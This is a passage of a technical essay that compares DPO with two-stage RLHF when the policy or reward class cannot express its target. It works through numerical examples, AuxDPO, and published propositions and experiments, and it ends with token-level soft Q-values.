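Gopalan and colleagues point out that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. This condition, often used in theories of offline training, limits how much more likely any policy in the class can make a response than the reference does. The example satisfies it, since the reference gives every response a probability of one third and no policy can more than triple that. People also compare every pair as many times as we like, so missing comparisons don't explain DPO's failure. Coverage ensures that a response can appear in the data, but it doesn't determine how often people compare it with each alternative.

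Equal counts do not always fix the problem either. Consider the same rewards and policy class, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference at $\theta = 2$, which gives the responses probabilities of about 87%, 2% and 12%. With equal counts, DPO lowers $\theta$ to 1.57. This moves probability from response 1 mostly to response 3, the worst of the three, and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The two-stage optimum instead raises $\theta$ to about 2.67 and the expected reward to 0.94.

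Suppose instead that both responses in each pair come from this reference policy. Most comparisons between different responses are then of pair 1–3, and DPO raises $\theta$ to about 2.43, which gives an expected reward of 0.93. Weighting pair 1–3 heavily therefore helps under this reference policy, although it hurt under the uniform one. Whether a set of counts helps depends on the reference policy, and the reason can be seen in the two-stage solution near the reference.

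### The two-stage solution as a natural-gradient step

When $\beta$ is large, the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and simple approximations of the reward and the penalty are accurate. Let $\theta_0$ be the reference's parameters, now possibly billions of them, and let $\Delta = \theta - \theta_0$ be the change. Define the score of a response as

$$s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|_{\theta = \theta_0}$$

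The score is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. To first order, the change in expected reward is $\Delta^\top \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* s]$, where the average is over prompts and the reference's own responses. The KL divergence has no first-order term, because it is at its minimum of zero at the reference. Its second-order term is $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $F = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s s^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix. Stage two therefore maximises

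$$\Delta^\top \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* s] - \frac{\beta}{2}\, \Delta^\top F \Delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\, F^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* s]$$

This is a natural-gradient step with step size $1/\beta$. Unlike an ordinary gradient step, which treats all parameters alike, it rescales the update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's output probabilities. If $F$ has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.

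In the three-response example, the scores at the uniform reference are 1, −1 and 0. The average of reward times score is $(1 - 2 + 0)/3 = -1/3$, and the Fisher information is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3$. Their ratio is $-1/2$, so $\theta^* = -1/(2\beta)$.

This formula depends on the true reward only through the average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^* s]$, so adding any function $v$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v s] = 0$ to the reward leaves the solution unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues use this to group reward functions into equivalence classes, where all the rewards in a class lead to the same policy.

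In the example, we can split the reward into two parts:

$$(1, 2, 0) = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right) + \left(\tfrac32, \tfrac32, 0\right)$$

The part $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ is a reward the policy class can express. The part $(\tfrac32, \tfrac32, 0)$ is the shared advantage of responses 1 and 2 over response 3. It has no effect on the two-stage solution near the reference, because a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and leaves response 3 at one third.

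The shared advantage is part of two of the gaps between responses that DPO fits. On pair 1–3, the part the policy can express contributes $-\tfrac12$ and the shared advantage contributes $+\tfrac32$, for a total of $+1$. DPO can fit this gap only by adjusting $\theta$ to raise response 1. On pair 2–3, the contributions are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$, so DPO overshoots there. On pair 1–2, the shared advantage cancels, so DPO finds the two-stage solution.

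DPO and the two-stage pipeline take the same step, even if the class can't express the true reward, when $\beta$ is large, reward gaps are small and both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, where the two-stage solution is a projection onto the implicit rewards. It minimises the squared error in the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and weights responses by their reference probabilities. When the gaps are small, DPO's divergence $d$ is also close to a squared error, one eighth of the squared difference between the gaps. If the pairs are independent samples from the reference, the average of that squared difference is exactly twice the variance of the error over single responses, which is what the two-stage solution minimises.

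In the example with equal counts, a squared error would give exactly $-1/(2\beta)$. DPO gives $-0.43/\beta$ instead because the sigmoid flattens for large gaps, which reduces the weight of pair 2–3. Most of the problem in Gopalan and colleagues' example therefore comes from pairs that don't follow the reference distribution. This is common in practice because offline datasets often contain responses that other models wrote.

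### The advantage of knowing the reward exactly

The local analysis holds only near the reference, but Proposition 3 of Shi and colleagues doesn't have that restriction. It assumes unlimited data, a reward class that contains $r^*$ and a policy class that doesn't contain $\pi^*$. The two-stage pipeline learns the true reward up to a constant and then maximises the regularised value over the policy class, so it finds the best policy in that class. DPO's policy comes from the same class, so its regularised value can't be higher and in some cases is lower.

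The proof is short because it makes two strong assumptions: stage one recovers the reward exactly, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy. If the reward class is also too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

Shi and colleagues use another three-response example to prove that the gap can be strict. Responses 1 and 2 both have reward $r$, response 3 has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy class is again a one-parameter family in which raising response 1's probability lowers response 2's, and response 3's probability is the geometric mean of the other two. If a policy in this class gives the two good responses equal probability, it has to give the bad one the same probability.

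DPO returns the uniform policy here for any $r$ and $\beta$. People are indifferent between responses 1 and 2, so half the labels on that pair favour each. Comparisons of response 1 with response 3 push the policy in one direction, and comparisons of response 2 with response 3 push it equally hard in the opposite direction. The two-stage pipeline can favour one good response over the other. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policies in the class put almost all their probability on one of the good responses. Either choice gives a regularised value of 0.89, against 0.67 for the uniform policy.

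This gap appears only when $\beta$ is below $r/3$. With a larger $\beta$, the penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the gain from avoiding response 3, so the two-stage pipeline also returns the uniform policy. This fits the natural-gradient formula, which gives a zero step here because the average of reward times score is zero. The failure in Shi and colleagues' example therefore exists only further from the reference than the one in Gopalan and colleagues' example, which occurs close to it.

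Proposition 4 shows that fresh samples do not necessarily solve the problem, even though online DPO changes which pairs people compare. Shi and colleagues set $r = 12$ and $\beta = 1$, and limit the class so that neither good response can be more than $e^4$ (about 55) times as likely as the other. They run online DPO with the sampling scheme that, under better conditions, makes each update approximate gradient ascent on the regularised value.

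Online DPO still returns the uniform policy. The best policies are at the two ends of the class, where the probabilities are 87%, 2% and 12%, or the same with the good responses swapped. Their regularised value is 9.93, while the uniform policy's is 8.00, the lowest in the class. But at either end, the policy's implicit reward predicts that one good response beats the other 98% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Training on fresh comparisons of the two repeatedly corrects that prediction, which moves the policy back towards uniform. The approximation to gradient ascent fails here because the rewards have a wide range and the implicit rewards are far from the true ones.

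These constructed cases establish only that a gap is possible, not how often it occurs in practice or how large it usually is. Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments with a partly frozen policy also suggest a gap.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use the equivalence classes to repair DPO. The two-stage solution doesn't depend on the part of the reward that satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[v s] = 0$, and DPO goes wrong because it has to fit that part with the policy's parameters. Their method, AuxDPO, gives the loss separate variables to fit it with. Each response in the dataset gets an adjustable offset, $\delta_i^w$ for the winner of pair $i$ and $\delta_i^l$ for the loser, and the loss becomes

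$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i^w) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i^l) + \delta_i^w - \delta_i^l\big) \;+\; \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\delta_i^w s_i^w + \delta_i^l s_i^l\big) \right\|^2$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, and $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the scores of the two responses. The penalty keeps the offsets close to the set of functions that don't affect the two-stage solution. Without it, the offsets alone could fit all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing. The trained policy doesn't use the offsets.

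In the three-response example, the offsets have the form $(c, c, 0)$, up to a constant. With $\theta = -1/(2\beta)$ and $c = \tfrac32$, the model matches all three gaps exactly, so how often each pair is compared no longer affects the fit. In Gopalan and colleagues' simulations, AuxDPO reached $\theta = -0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.20 with both the balanced and the unbalanced counts.

However, the best policy in the class at $\beta = 1$ is near $\theta = -1$. AuxDPO matches the large-$\beta$ approximation to the two-stage solution, and $\beta = 1$ is too small for that approximation to be accurate here. The regularised value is 1.12 for AuxDPO, 1.11 for DPO with equal counts and 1.15 for the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the approximation errors vanish as $\beta$ grows, but developers often use a $\beta$ near 0.1, where the optimal policy can be very far from the reference.

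At $\beta = 0.1$, the two-stage optimum in the example is close to $\theta = -20$, while the large-$\beta$ formula gives $-5$. This error has little effect because both policies choose response 2 more than 99% of the time. The direction of the step matters much more. DPO trained mostly on pair 1–3 goes to $\theta = +10$ and almost always produces response 1, for an expected reward of 1.00 where nearly 2.00 was possible. So the local theory can still identify a serious failure at realistic settings, even if it doesn't predict the size of the step.

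### Tests on language models

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, in subjects from law to chemistry. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback, a large general collection of preference pairs, or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro. Each MMLU-Pro pair had the correct answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. They then checked the answers the model generated.

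| Training pairs | Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's gain over DPO is 12 points after training on UltraFeedback and about 5 after training on MMLU-Pro. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the model's accuracy in half of the ten subjects that Gopalan and colleagues list separately. In law, for example, accuracy was 27.3% before training, 23.6% after DPO, and 34.5% after AuxDPO.

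Another measure was how often each model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO beat DPO for all three models on both MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments. However, IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO with Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

It's hard to tell from these results how much misspecification hurt DPO. The main tables compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, not with a two-stage run on the same data, so they don't show whether AuxDPO came closer to the two-stage policy, as the theory predicts. Accuracy on exam questions is also a poor proxy for the reward behind UltraFeedback's preferences. And IPO and DPOP achieved a good part of AuxDPO's gain over DPO on UltraFeedback without any offsets, so some of DPO's weakness there may have had other causes.

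The penalty also has a problem at this scale. The 8-billion-parameter runs adjusted every weight, so each response's score is a vector with 8 billion entries. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 rows, or 680,000 responses. Unless some of their score vectors are exact linear combinations of others, the penalty is zero only when every offset is zero, and AuxDPO with an exact constraint would be the same as DPO. The implementation instead applies the penalty to one small batch at a time and adds a term that rewards larger offsets to keep them from vanishing. These offsets probably affect the policy in ways the theory excludes. They may still be useful, perhaps by absorbing labels that are hard to fit, but then the explanation for the gain is different from the theory's.

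### Are large models restricted in this sense?

In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk about the same work, Gopalan (2025) argues that real language models are restricted because they have a finite number of parameters. A reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt. Gopalan says a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters cannot express that much variety, which is clearly right as a matter of counting.

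Yang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Their theory includes an expressiveness gap for the policy class, defined as the largest error that its best-fitting policy makes on any pair in the dataset. They assume this gap will be small for overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training examples, but they do not measure it.

Both can be right, because Gopalan's argument is about all possible text and Yang and colleagues' assumption is about the pairs in a dataset. The sum in the projection theorem includes only pairs that people compared. If a model can match the true preference probabilities on all of those pairs at once, every term is zero and the counts don't matter, even if there are many rewards over unseen text that the model can't express. Such a match seems plausible with 8 billion parameters and under a million responses. The remaining differences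 between DPO and the two-stage pipeline would then come from noisy labels and from how each network generalizes to responses outside the data.

I would not take the parameter count as settling the matter, though.

Two nearly identical responses have nearly identical scores, so giving them very different rewards can require a large change in the weights. A short training run may not make that change. Many developers also adjust only a small part of the network, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

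Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained, from the last quarter of the layers to all of them, with 20 runs per setting. They also tried training only the last layer, or only small LoRA matrices within it. Accuracy generally rose with the share of trainable parameters, but with diminishing returns beyond 75%. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, where the theory gives reason to expect a benefit. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues measure how far the best implicit reward is from the true one when a large model is fully fine-tuned.

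## When the reward class is too small, or both are

In the previous section, the two-stage pipeline had the advantage of using the true reward. In practice it has to learn a reward model, and if the model's class does not contain the true reward, fitting it loses some of the information in the comparisons before policy training starts. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons directly, so it can keep that information.

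### A reward model that misses a distinction

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. The policy can be any distribution over the three responses, but the reward model must give the first two responses the same score. For example, it might detect whether an answer is correct but not whether it is clear. Only gaps between scores matter, so we can write its scores as $(c, c, 0)$.

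People compare all three pairs equally often. Response 1 beats response 3 in 73% of comparisons and response 2 beats it in 88%, but the reward model must predict the same percentage for both. The best fit is the average:

$$\sigma(c) = \frac{\sigma(1) + \sigma(2)}{2} \approx 0.806, \qquad c \approx 1.42$$

The model predicts an even split between responses 1 and 2 at any $c$, although response 2 wins 73% of the time. Stage two then weights the responses by $e^{1.42}$, $e^{1.42}$ and 1.

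| Policy | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 45%, 45%, 11% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| DPO | 24%, 67%, 9% | 1.58 | 1.31 |

Further policy training can't close this gap, because the learned reward doesn't score response 2 above response 1. A smaller $\beta$ widens the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two-stage policy splits its probability almost evenly between responses 1 and 2, for an expected reward of 1.50, while DPO nearly always produces response 2, for an expected reward of almost 2.00.

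The result of the two-stage pipeline now depends on how often people compare each pair. If they mostly compare responses 1 and 3, $c$ is close to 1, and if they mostly compare responses 2 and 3, it is close to 2. DPO returns the same policy in both cases because it can fit every pair exactly.

Shi and colleagues state the general result in their Proposition 5. If the policy class contains the optimal policy $\pi^*$ but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO reaches $\pi^*$ with unlimited comparisons, because $\pi^*$ predicts every preference probability correctly. The two-stage pipeline can do no better. If the policy class is unrestricted, the pipeline always does worse, because a reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant for each prompt has a different optimal policy.

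Shi and colleagues show how large the loss can be by applying the constraint from their earlier example to the reward model instead of the policy. Responses 1 and 2 both have reward $r$, response 3 has reward 0, and the reward model's score for response 3 must be the average of its scores for the other two. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. Stage two then optimises only the KL penalty, so it returns the reference policy. With $r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that policy has a regularised value of 0.67, while DPO's has 0.96.

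### The four cases

Combining this result with those of the previous two sections gives four cases, all with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods reach the optimal policy | DPO reaches the optimal policy; the two-stage pipeline can fall short |
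| **Policy class does not contain it** | The two-stage pipeline finds the best policy in the class; DPO and online DPO can fall short | Either method can do better; they tie if the classes are isomorphic, and online DPO can then beat both |

When neither the reward class nor the policy class contains its target, neither approach is better in general, and the examples that show this vary greatly in importance.

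### Fresh comparisons when both classes are too small

If the reward class and the implicit reward class are isomorphic, the two-stage pipeline and offline DPO return the same flawed policy. Shi and colleagues' Proposition 7 shows that online DPO can do better. Their example has true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference. As in their earlier online DPO example, the policy class requires response 3's probability to be the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, and neither response 1 nor response 2 can be more than $e^4$ times as likely as the other.

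With reward gaps this large, response 2 beats response 3 almost every time. But any policy in this family that makes response 1 likelier than response 3 also makes response 2 less likely than response 3. In offline DPO, a third of the comparisons between different responses pair response 2 with response 3, and fitting them limits the probability of response 1. Training ends with probabilities of 59%, 13% and 28% for responses 1, 2 and 3, and a regularised value of 15.6.

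Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so comparisons of responses 2 and 3 become rarer as response 2 does. At the offline solution, these comparisons would make up only 13% of those between different responses. Response 1 keeps gaining probability until the policy reaches the edge of the class, where responses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. The regularised value there is 20.3, the highest in the class.

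Online DPO also helps in the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. With isomorphic classes and equal counts, it settles at $\theta \approx -0.87$, where its regularised value matches the best policy's value of 2.15 to two decimal places. Offline DPO and the two-stage pipeline reach 2.11.

However, Proposition 7 shows only that such cases exist. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, if people compared responses 2 and 3 about five times as often as each of the other pairs, offline DPO would learn almost exactly the best policy and do slightly better than online DPO. In Shi and colleagues' earlier example with two equally good responses, online and offline DPO both returned the uniform policy.

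The benefit comes from the fresh comparisons, and a two-stage pipeline can use those too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies a pipeline that repeatedly collects preferences, trains a reward model and optimises the policy against it. In the example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, retraining the reward model twice on fresh pairs would take the two-stage policy to the same edge of the class that online DPO reaches. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) instead corrects the reward model for the change in the policy's responses, without new samples or labels.

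### When one class contains the other

Shi and colleagues also consider classes of different sizes. In Proposition 8, the implicit reward class contains everything in the reward class and more, so DPO could do better than the two-stage pipeline. For example, suppose the only available reward model gives all three responses the same score, while the policy can be any distribution except exactly $\pi^*$. DPO can then get arbitrarily close to $\pi^*$, while the two-stage pipeline returns the reference policy.

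The two-stage pipeline can also do better, though in their example this is luck. The true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, $\beta = 0.1$, and DPO returns the uniform policy, as before under the same constraint. The reward class contains a single function, which scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0 and so ranks the bad response above one of the good ones. Optimising against it gives probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%, and a regularised value of 0.73 compared with DPO's 0.67. These scores predict people's choices worse than three equal scores would. The policy improves anyway because, in this policy class, a small move away from uniform in either direction raises the value.

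In Proposition 9, the reward class is the larger one. Shi and colleagues add one function to it, with scores of 2, 2 and 0. This function doubles the true gaps but keeps the responses in the right order, and it fits the comparisons better than any other function in the class. Stage two can use it to favour one of the good responses when $\beta$ is small, while DPO stays at the uniform policy.

For the opposite result, they keep the added function and allow only policies that make response 1 at least $e^{20}$ times as likely as response 2. DPO learns a ratio of $e^{20}$, the best one allowed. The doubled scores raise the two-stage policy's ratio to about $e^{40}$. This satisfies the proposition, but the difference in regularised value is only about 0.000005, because both policies produce response 1 almost every time. The example proves that a larger reward class can hurt, but it gives no reason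 to expect a noticeable loss.

Shi and colleagues conclude from these cases that, in general, the difference between the methods comes from the quality of the rewards they learn, because each method returns the best policy in the class for its learned reward. Quality depends on more than how well the reward fits the comparisons, since the reward with scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 fits them badly and still leads to the better policy.

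They work out a better measure for the case where the policy class can express the optimal policy $\pi_r$ of every reward $r$ in the reward class. The regularised value of that policy under the true reward is

$$V(\pi_r) = \beta \log Z_r + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[r^*(y) - r(y)\big]$$

where $Z_r$ is the normalising sum for $r$. Following the gradient of this value is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to reducing

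$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_r}\Big[\big(r^*(y) - r^*(y')\big) - \big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\Big]^2$$

with the sampling distribution held fixed at each step. So the errors that matter are those in the reward gaps between responses that the trained policy would actually produce. Ordinary reward modelling uses whatever pairs are in the dataset. It also measures error in preference probabilities, which barely change once a gap is large.

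In the example with scores $(c, c, 0)$, the squared error would give $c = 1.5$ instead of 1.42, which raises the regularised value by only 0.0003. The choice of measure can matter much more when the dataset's responses are unlike the policy's.

### A constant error for the two-stage pipeline

Nika and colleagues consider a reward class that is too small when the dataset is finite. Their reward models are linear functions of fixed features, and their policies are log-linear, which means that the log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. They assume that some linear reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response. They leave the KL penalty out of their yardstick, so the cost of regularisation counts as a loss. Apart from that cost and the sampling error, their upper bounds on the loss in expected reward are

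$$\text{two-stage: } 2\varepsilon, \qquad \text{DPO: } \min\big\{\,2\varepsilon,\; C\,\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*} \,\|\, \pi^*)\,\big\}$$

Here $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the log-linear policy closest to $\pi^*$, and $C$ does not depend on $\beta$ or the size of the dataset. More data does not reduce the two-stage pipeline's $2\varepsilon$ term. If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, the KL divergence is zero and DPO's extra error disappears, which agrees with Proposition 5.

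If the policy class doesn't contain $\pi^*$, Nika and colleagues suggest making $\beta$ smaller as the dataset grows, so that DPO's extra term shrinks to zero. A smaller $\beta$ increases DPO's sampling error for a given dataset, and the approach works only if the KL divergence stays bounded, even though $\pi^*$ changes with $\beta$. The product $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*} \| \pi^*)$ equals the regularised value lost by using $\pi_{\theta^*}$ instead of $\pi^*$.

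Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, and every policy in the class assigns at least 10% probability to a response with reward 0. As $\beta$ falls, $\pi^*$ becomes almost certain to choose the best response, and the loss approaches a value of at least 0.1. The KL divergence then grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ and cancels the benefit of the smaller $\beta$. Log-linear policies with bounded weights, the kind Nika and colleagues study, give every response a minimum probability like this.

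The constant $C$ is also a problem for language models because, in the proof, it includes a factor equal to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Unless the KL divergence is almost exactly zero, the smaller of DPO's two bounds is therefore $2\varepsilon$, the same as for the two-stage pipeline.

These bounds are upper limits, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In the example with scores $(c, c, 0)$, the best approximation has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the bound allows the two-stage pipeline to lose up to 1 from misspecification, but its expected reward is only 0.24 below DPO's.

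### Experiments with weakened models

Shi and colleagues tested the cases with GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-answering samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and quality preferences, then used 10,000 of its prompts for policy training and 2,000 for evaluation. The true reward was again the existing harmlessness model, so they could score any response exactly. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

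To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they replaced the output layer of the fine-tuned GPT-2 with a linear one, froze everything except that layer and the last block, and trained the model on the dataset's labels for which response was safer. The strong reward was the true reward.

| Reward used by the two-stage runs | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
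| True reward | All layers trained | Two-stage, clearly so at larger reward scales |
| True reward | First half frozen | Two-stage |
| Weak reward model | All layers trained | Online DPO |
| Weak reward model | First half frozen | Online DPO |

The three runs with a weakened component match the theory. For the last row, where the theory allows either outcome, Shi and colleagues suggest the reward model was too weak.

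The comparisons with a weak reward model also favour DPO because the two methods had different information. Online DPO, the direct method in these runs, got its training signal from the true reward, evaluated on each fresh pair, while the two-stage runs had to use the weak reward model. In practice, a developer who could get accurate labels on fresh responses could also use them to improve the reward model. If online DPO had taken its labels from the weak reward model, it would have learned from the same errors. The experiment shows that the errors of a bad reward model can outweigh the gains from the two-stage method, but it does not show that DPO would do better with the same information.

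It also can't separate the effect of a small reward class from other errors. The weak reward model was trained on only 9,000 comparisons, using the dataset's labels, which may disagree with the harmlessness model that defined the true reward. A larger network trained on the same labels might have made some of the same errors.

The comparison with a frozen policy is cleaner. Both methods sampled two responses from the current policy and used the same true reward. Instead of PPO, the two-stage runs minimised the squared difference between the two responses' reward gap and their implicit reward gap, while online DPO used a logistic loss. The difference in results therefore comes mainly from the loss, as the theory predicts, with little of the instability that PPO might add.

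It is unclear how far these results carry over to current models. Responses were at most 256 tokens long, and Shi and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively. Freezing layers makes a class smaller, but nobody measured how far the frozen policy class was from the optimal policy. No run used offline DPO, the method Proposition 5 is about.

### Which case resembles practice

Early language models trained with RLHF seemed to fit the case of a weak reward model and a strong policy. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), larger reward models reached a lower validation loss but were unstable and expensive. The small model was therefore somewhat less accurate, but this doesn't prove that its class lacked the true reward, because larger networks often learn more from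 the same data.

Shi and colleagues describe reward models larger than the policy as uncommon, but newer work has used them with good results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters and compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion. The largest reward model worked best, and the policy was prone to exploiting errors in the smallest.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with online DPO, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to label the pairs. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the results. When the policy had 4 billion parameters and the judge output only a verdict, increasing the judge's size kept improving the policy, even past the policy's own size. Size had a less regular effect for judges that wrote out their reasoning first. The results show that when a model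 provides the labels, online DPO depends on the quality of its reward signal, much as the two-stage pipeline does.

Larger reward models help on some tasks but not others. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), policies trained with PPO did better on mathematics, science and coding tests with a 32-billion-parameter reward model than with a 9-billion-parameter one. The smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of general alignment. The paper suggests that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference labels, which would be a problem of limited data rather than too small a reward class.

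The loss that each model reaches on the same large set of comparisons is therefore a better guide than model size to which of the four cases applies. In the example with scores $(c, c, 0)$, the reward model's average loss can't fall below 0.56, while DPO reaches 0.51, the lowest that noisy labels allow. If a reward model's loss levels off above that of DPO's implicit reward, even with plenty of data and training, the reward model probably can't express something that the policy can.

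Even then, the loss doesn't determine which policy will be better. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the most accurate reward model was not necessarily the most effective. A reward model could also hinder training by giving similar scores to most of the policy's responses, and the best reward model depended on the initial policy.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the 32-billion-parameter judge more often than verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the judge that rated the policies was itself verdict-only, so its similarity to the verdict-only judges may partly explain the result.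 A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

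## Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

Whether each class contains its target is all that matters with unlimited comparisons, but when comparisons are limited, it also matters how complicated the target is. The targets differ for a reward model and a policy, even when both are learned from the same preferences. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token in turn, and whether a token is a good choice depends on what the policy is likely to write after it.

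### The value of an unfinished response

Write $y_t$ for token $t$ of a response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_t = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the policy gives token $t$, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the same token's probability under the reference policy. Training can't set the terms of this sum independently, because the probabilities at each position must add up to 1. Making one token more likely therefore makes others at that position less likely.

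Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the optimal policy looks like token by token. Shi and colleagues restate the result in a form that keeps the reference policy separate:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same shape as the formula for whole responses, with $q^*$ in place of the reward. The function $q^*$ is a soft Q-function. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after an action, which here means writing a token. The definition works backwards from the end of the response:

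$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} r^*(x, y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response} \\[4pt] \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})} \exp\!\big(q^*(s \mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For the token before that, it is an average of this reward over the tokens $s$ that the reference policy might write next, and the exponential gives extra weight to tokens with higher rewards. Repeating this step back to the first token makes the value of any unfinished response a soft average of the true reward over every way the reference policy might finish it. This is close to the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and approaches the reward of the best possible ending as $\beta$ shrinks.

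In the optimal policy, each token's term in the implicit reward is the change in value from adding that token, $q^*(y_t) - q^*(y_{t-1})$. The value before the first token is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Summing the terms cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r^*(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, the implicit reward of the whole response. The policy still has to get the intermediate values right, because only one set of token probabilities produces the correct totals.

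### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and $\beta = 1$. The response AC has a reward of 2 and the other three have a reward of 0. A might stand for the opening line of a maths solution, and C for a correct completion of it.

If the reference policy chooses evenly at both steps, the value of starting with A is

$$q^*(A) = \log\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{0}\right) = \log \frac{e^2 + 1}{2} \approx 1.43$$

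Now suppose the reference policy still chooses evenly between A and B, but after A it writes C only 1% of the time. The value of A falls to $\log(0.01\,e^2 + 0.99)$, or about 0.06. The value of B is 0 in both cases.

| | C has a 50% chance after A | C has a 1% chance after A |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of AC | 2 | 2 |
| Value of A | 1.43 | 0.06 |
| Optimal probability of A | 81% | 52% |
| Optimal probability of C after A | 88% | 7% |
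| Implicit reward from A | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Implicit reward from C | 0.57 | 1.94 |

The reward model has to learn the same thing in both columns, which is to score AC two points above everything else. The policy has to learn something different in each. With the first reference policy, it should strongly favour A. With the second, A is hardly better than B, because raising C from 1% to a probability that would make A clearly better would incur a large KL penalty.

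At $\beta = 0.1$, the two values of A would be 1.93 and 1.54. Either would make the policy almost certain to write A first, so the difference between them barely affects the choice of first token. How much the reference policy complicates the target depends on $\beta$ and on how close the competing options are.

The example also suggests that a developer who switches to another starting model can keep the same reward model, provided it is accurate on the new model's responses. With DPO, the new starting model changes the values, so the policy has to learn the token probabilities again.

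### Who pays for learning the values

The policy in a two-stage pipeline has to learn the same token probabilities. If the reward model is perfect, the optimal policy is the same one DPO aims for, and $q^*$ describes it just as well. PPO trains a value network to estimate such values.

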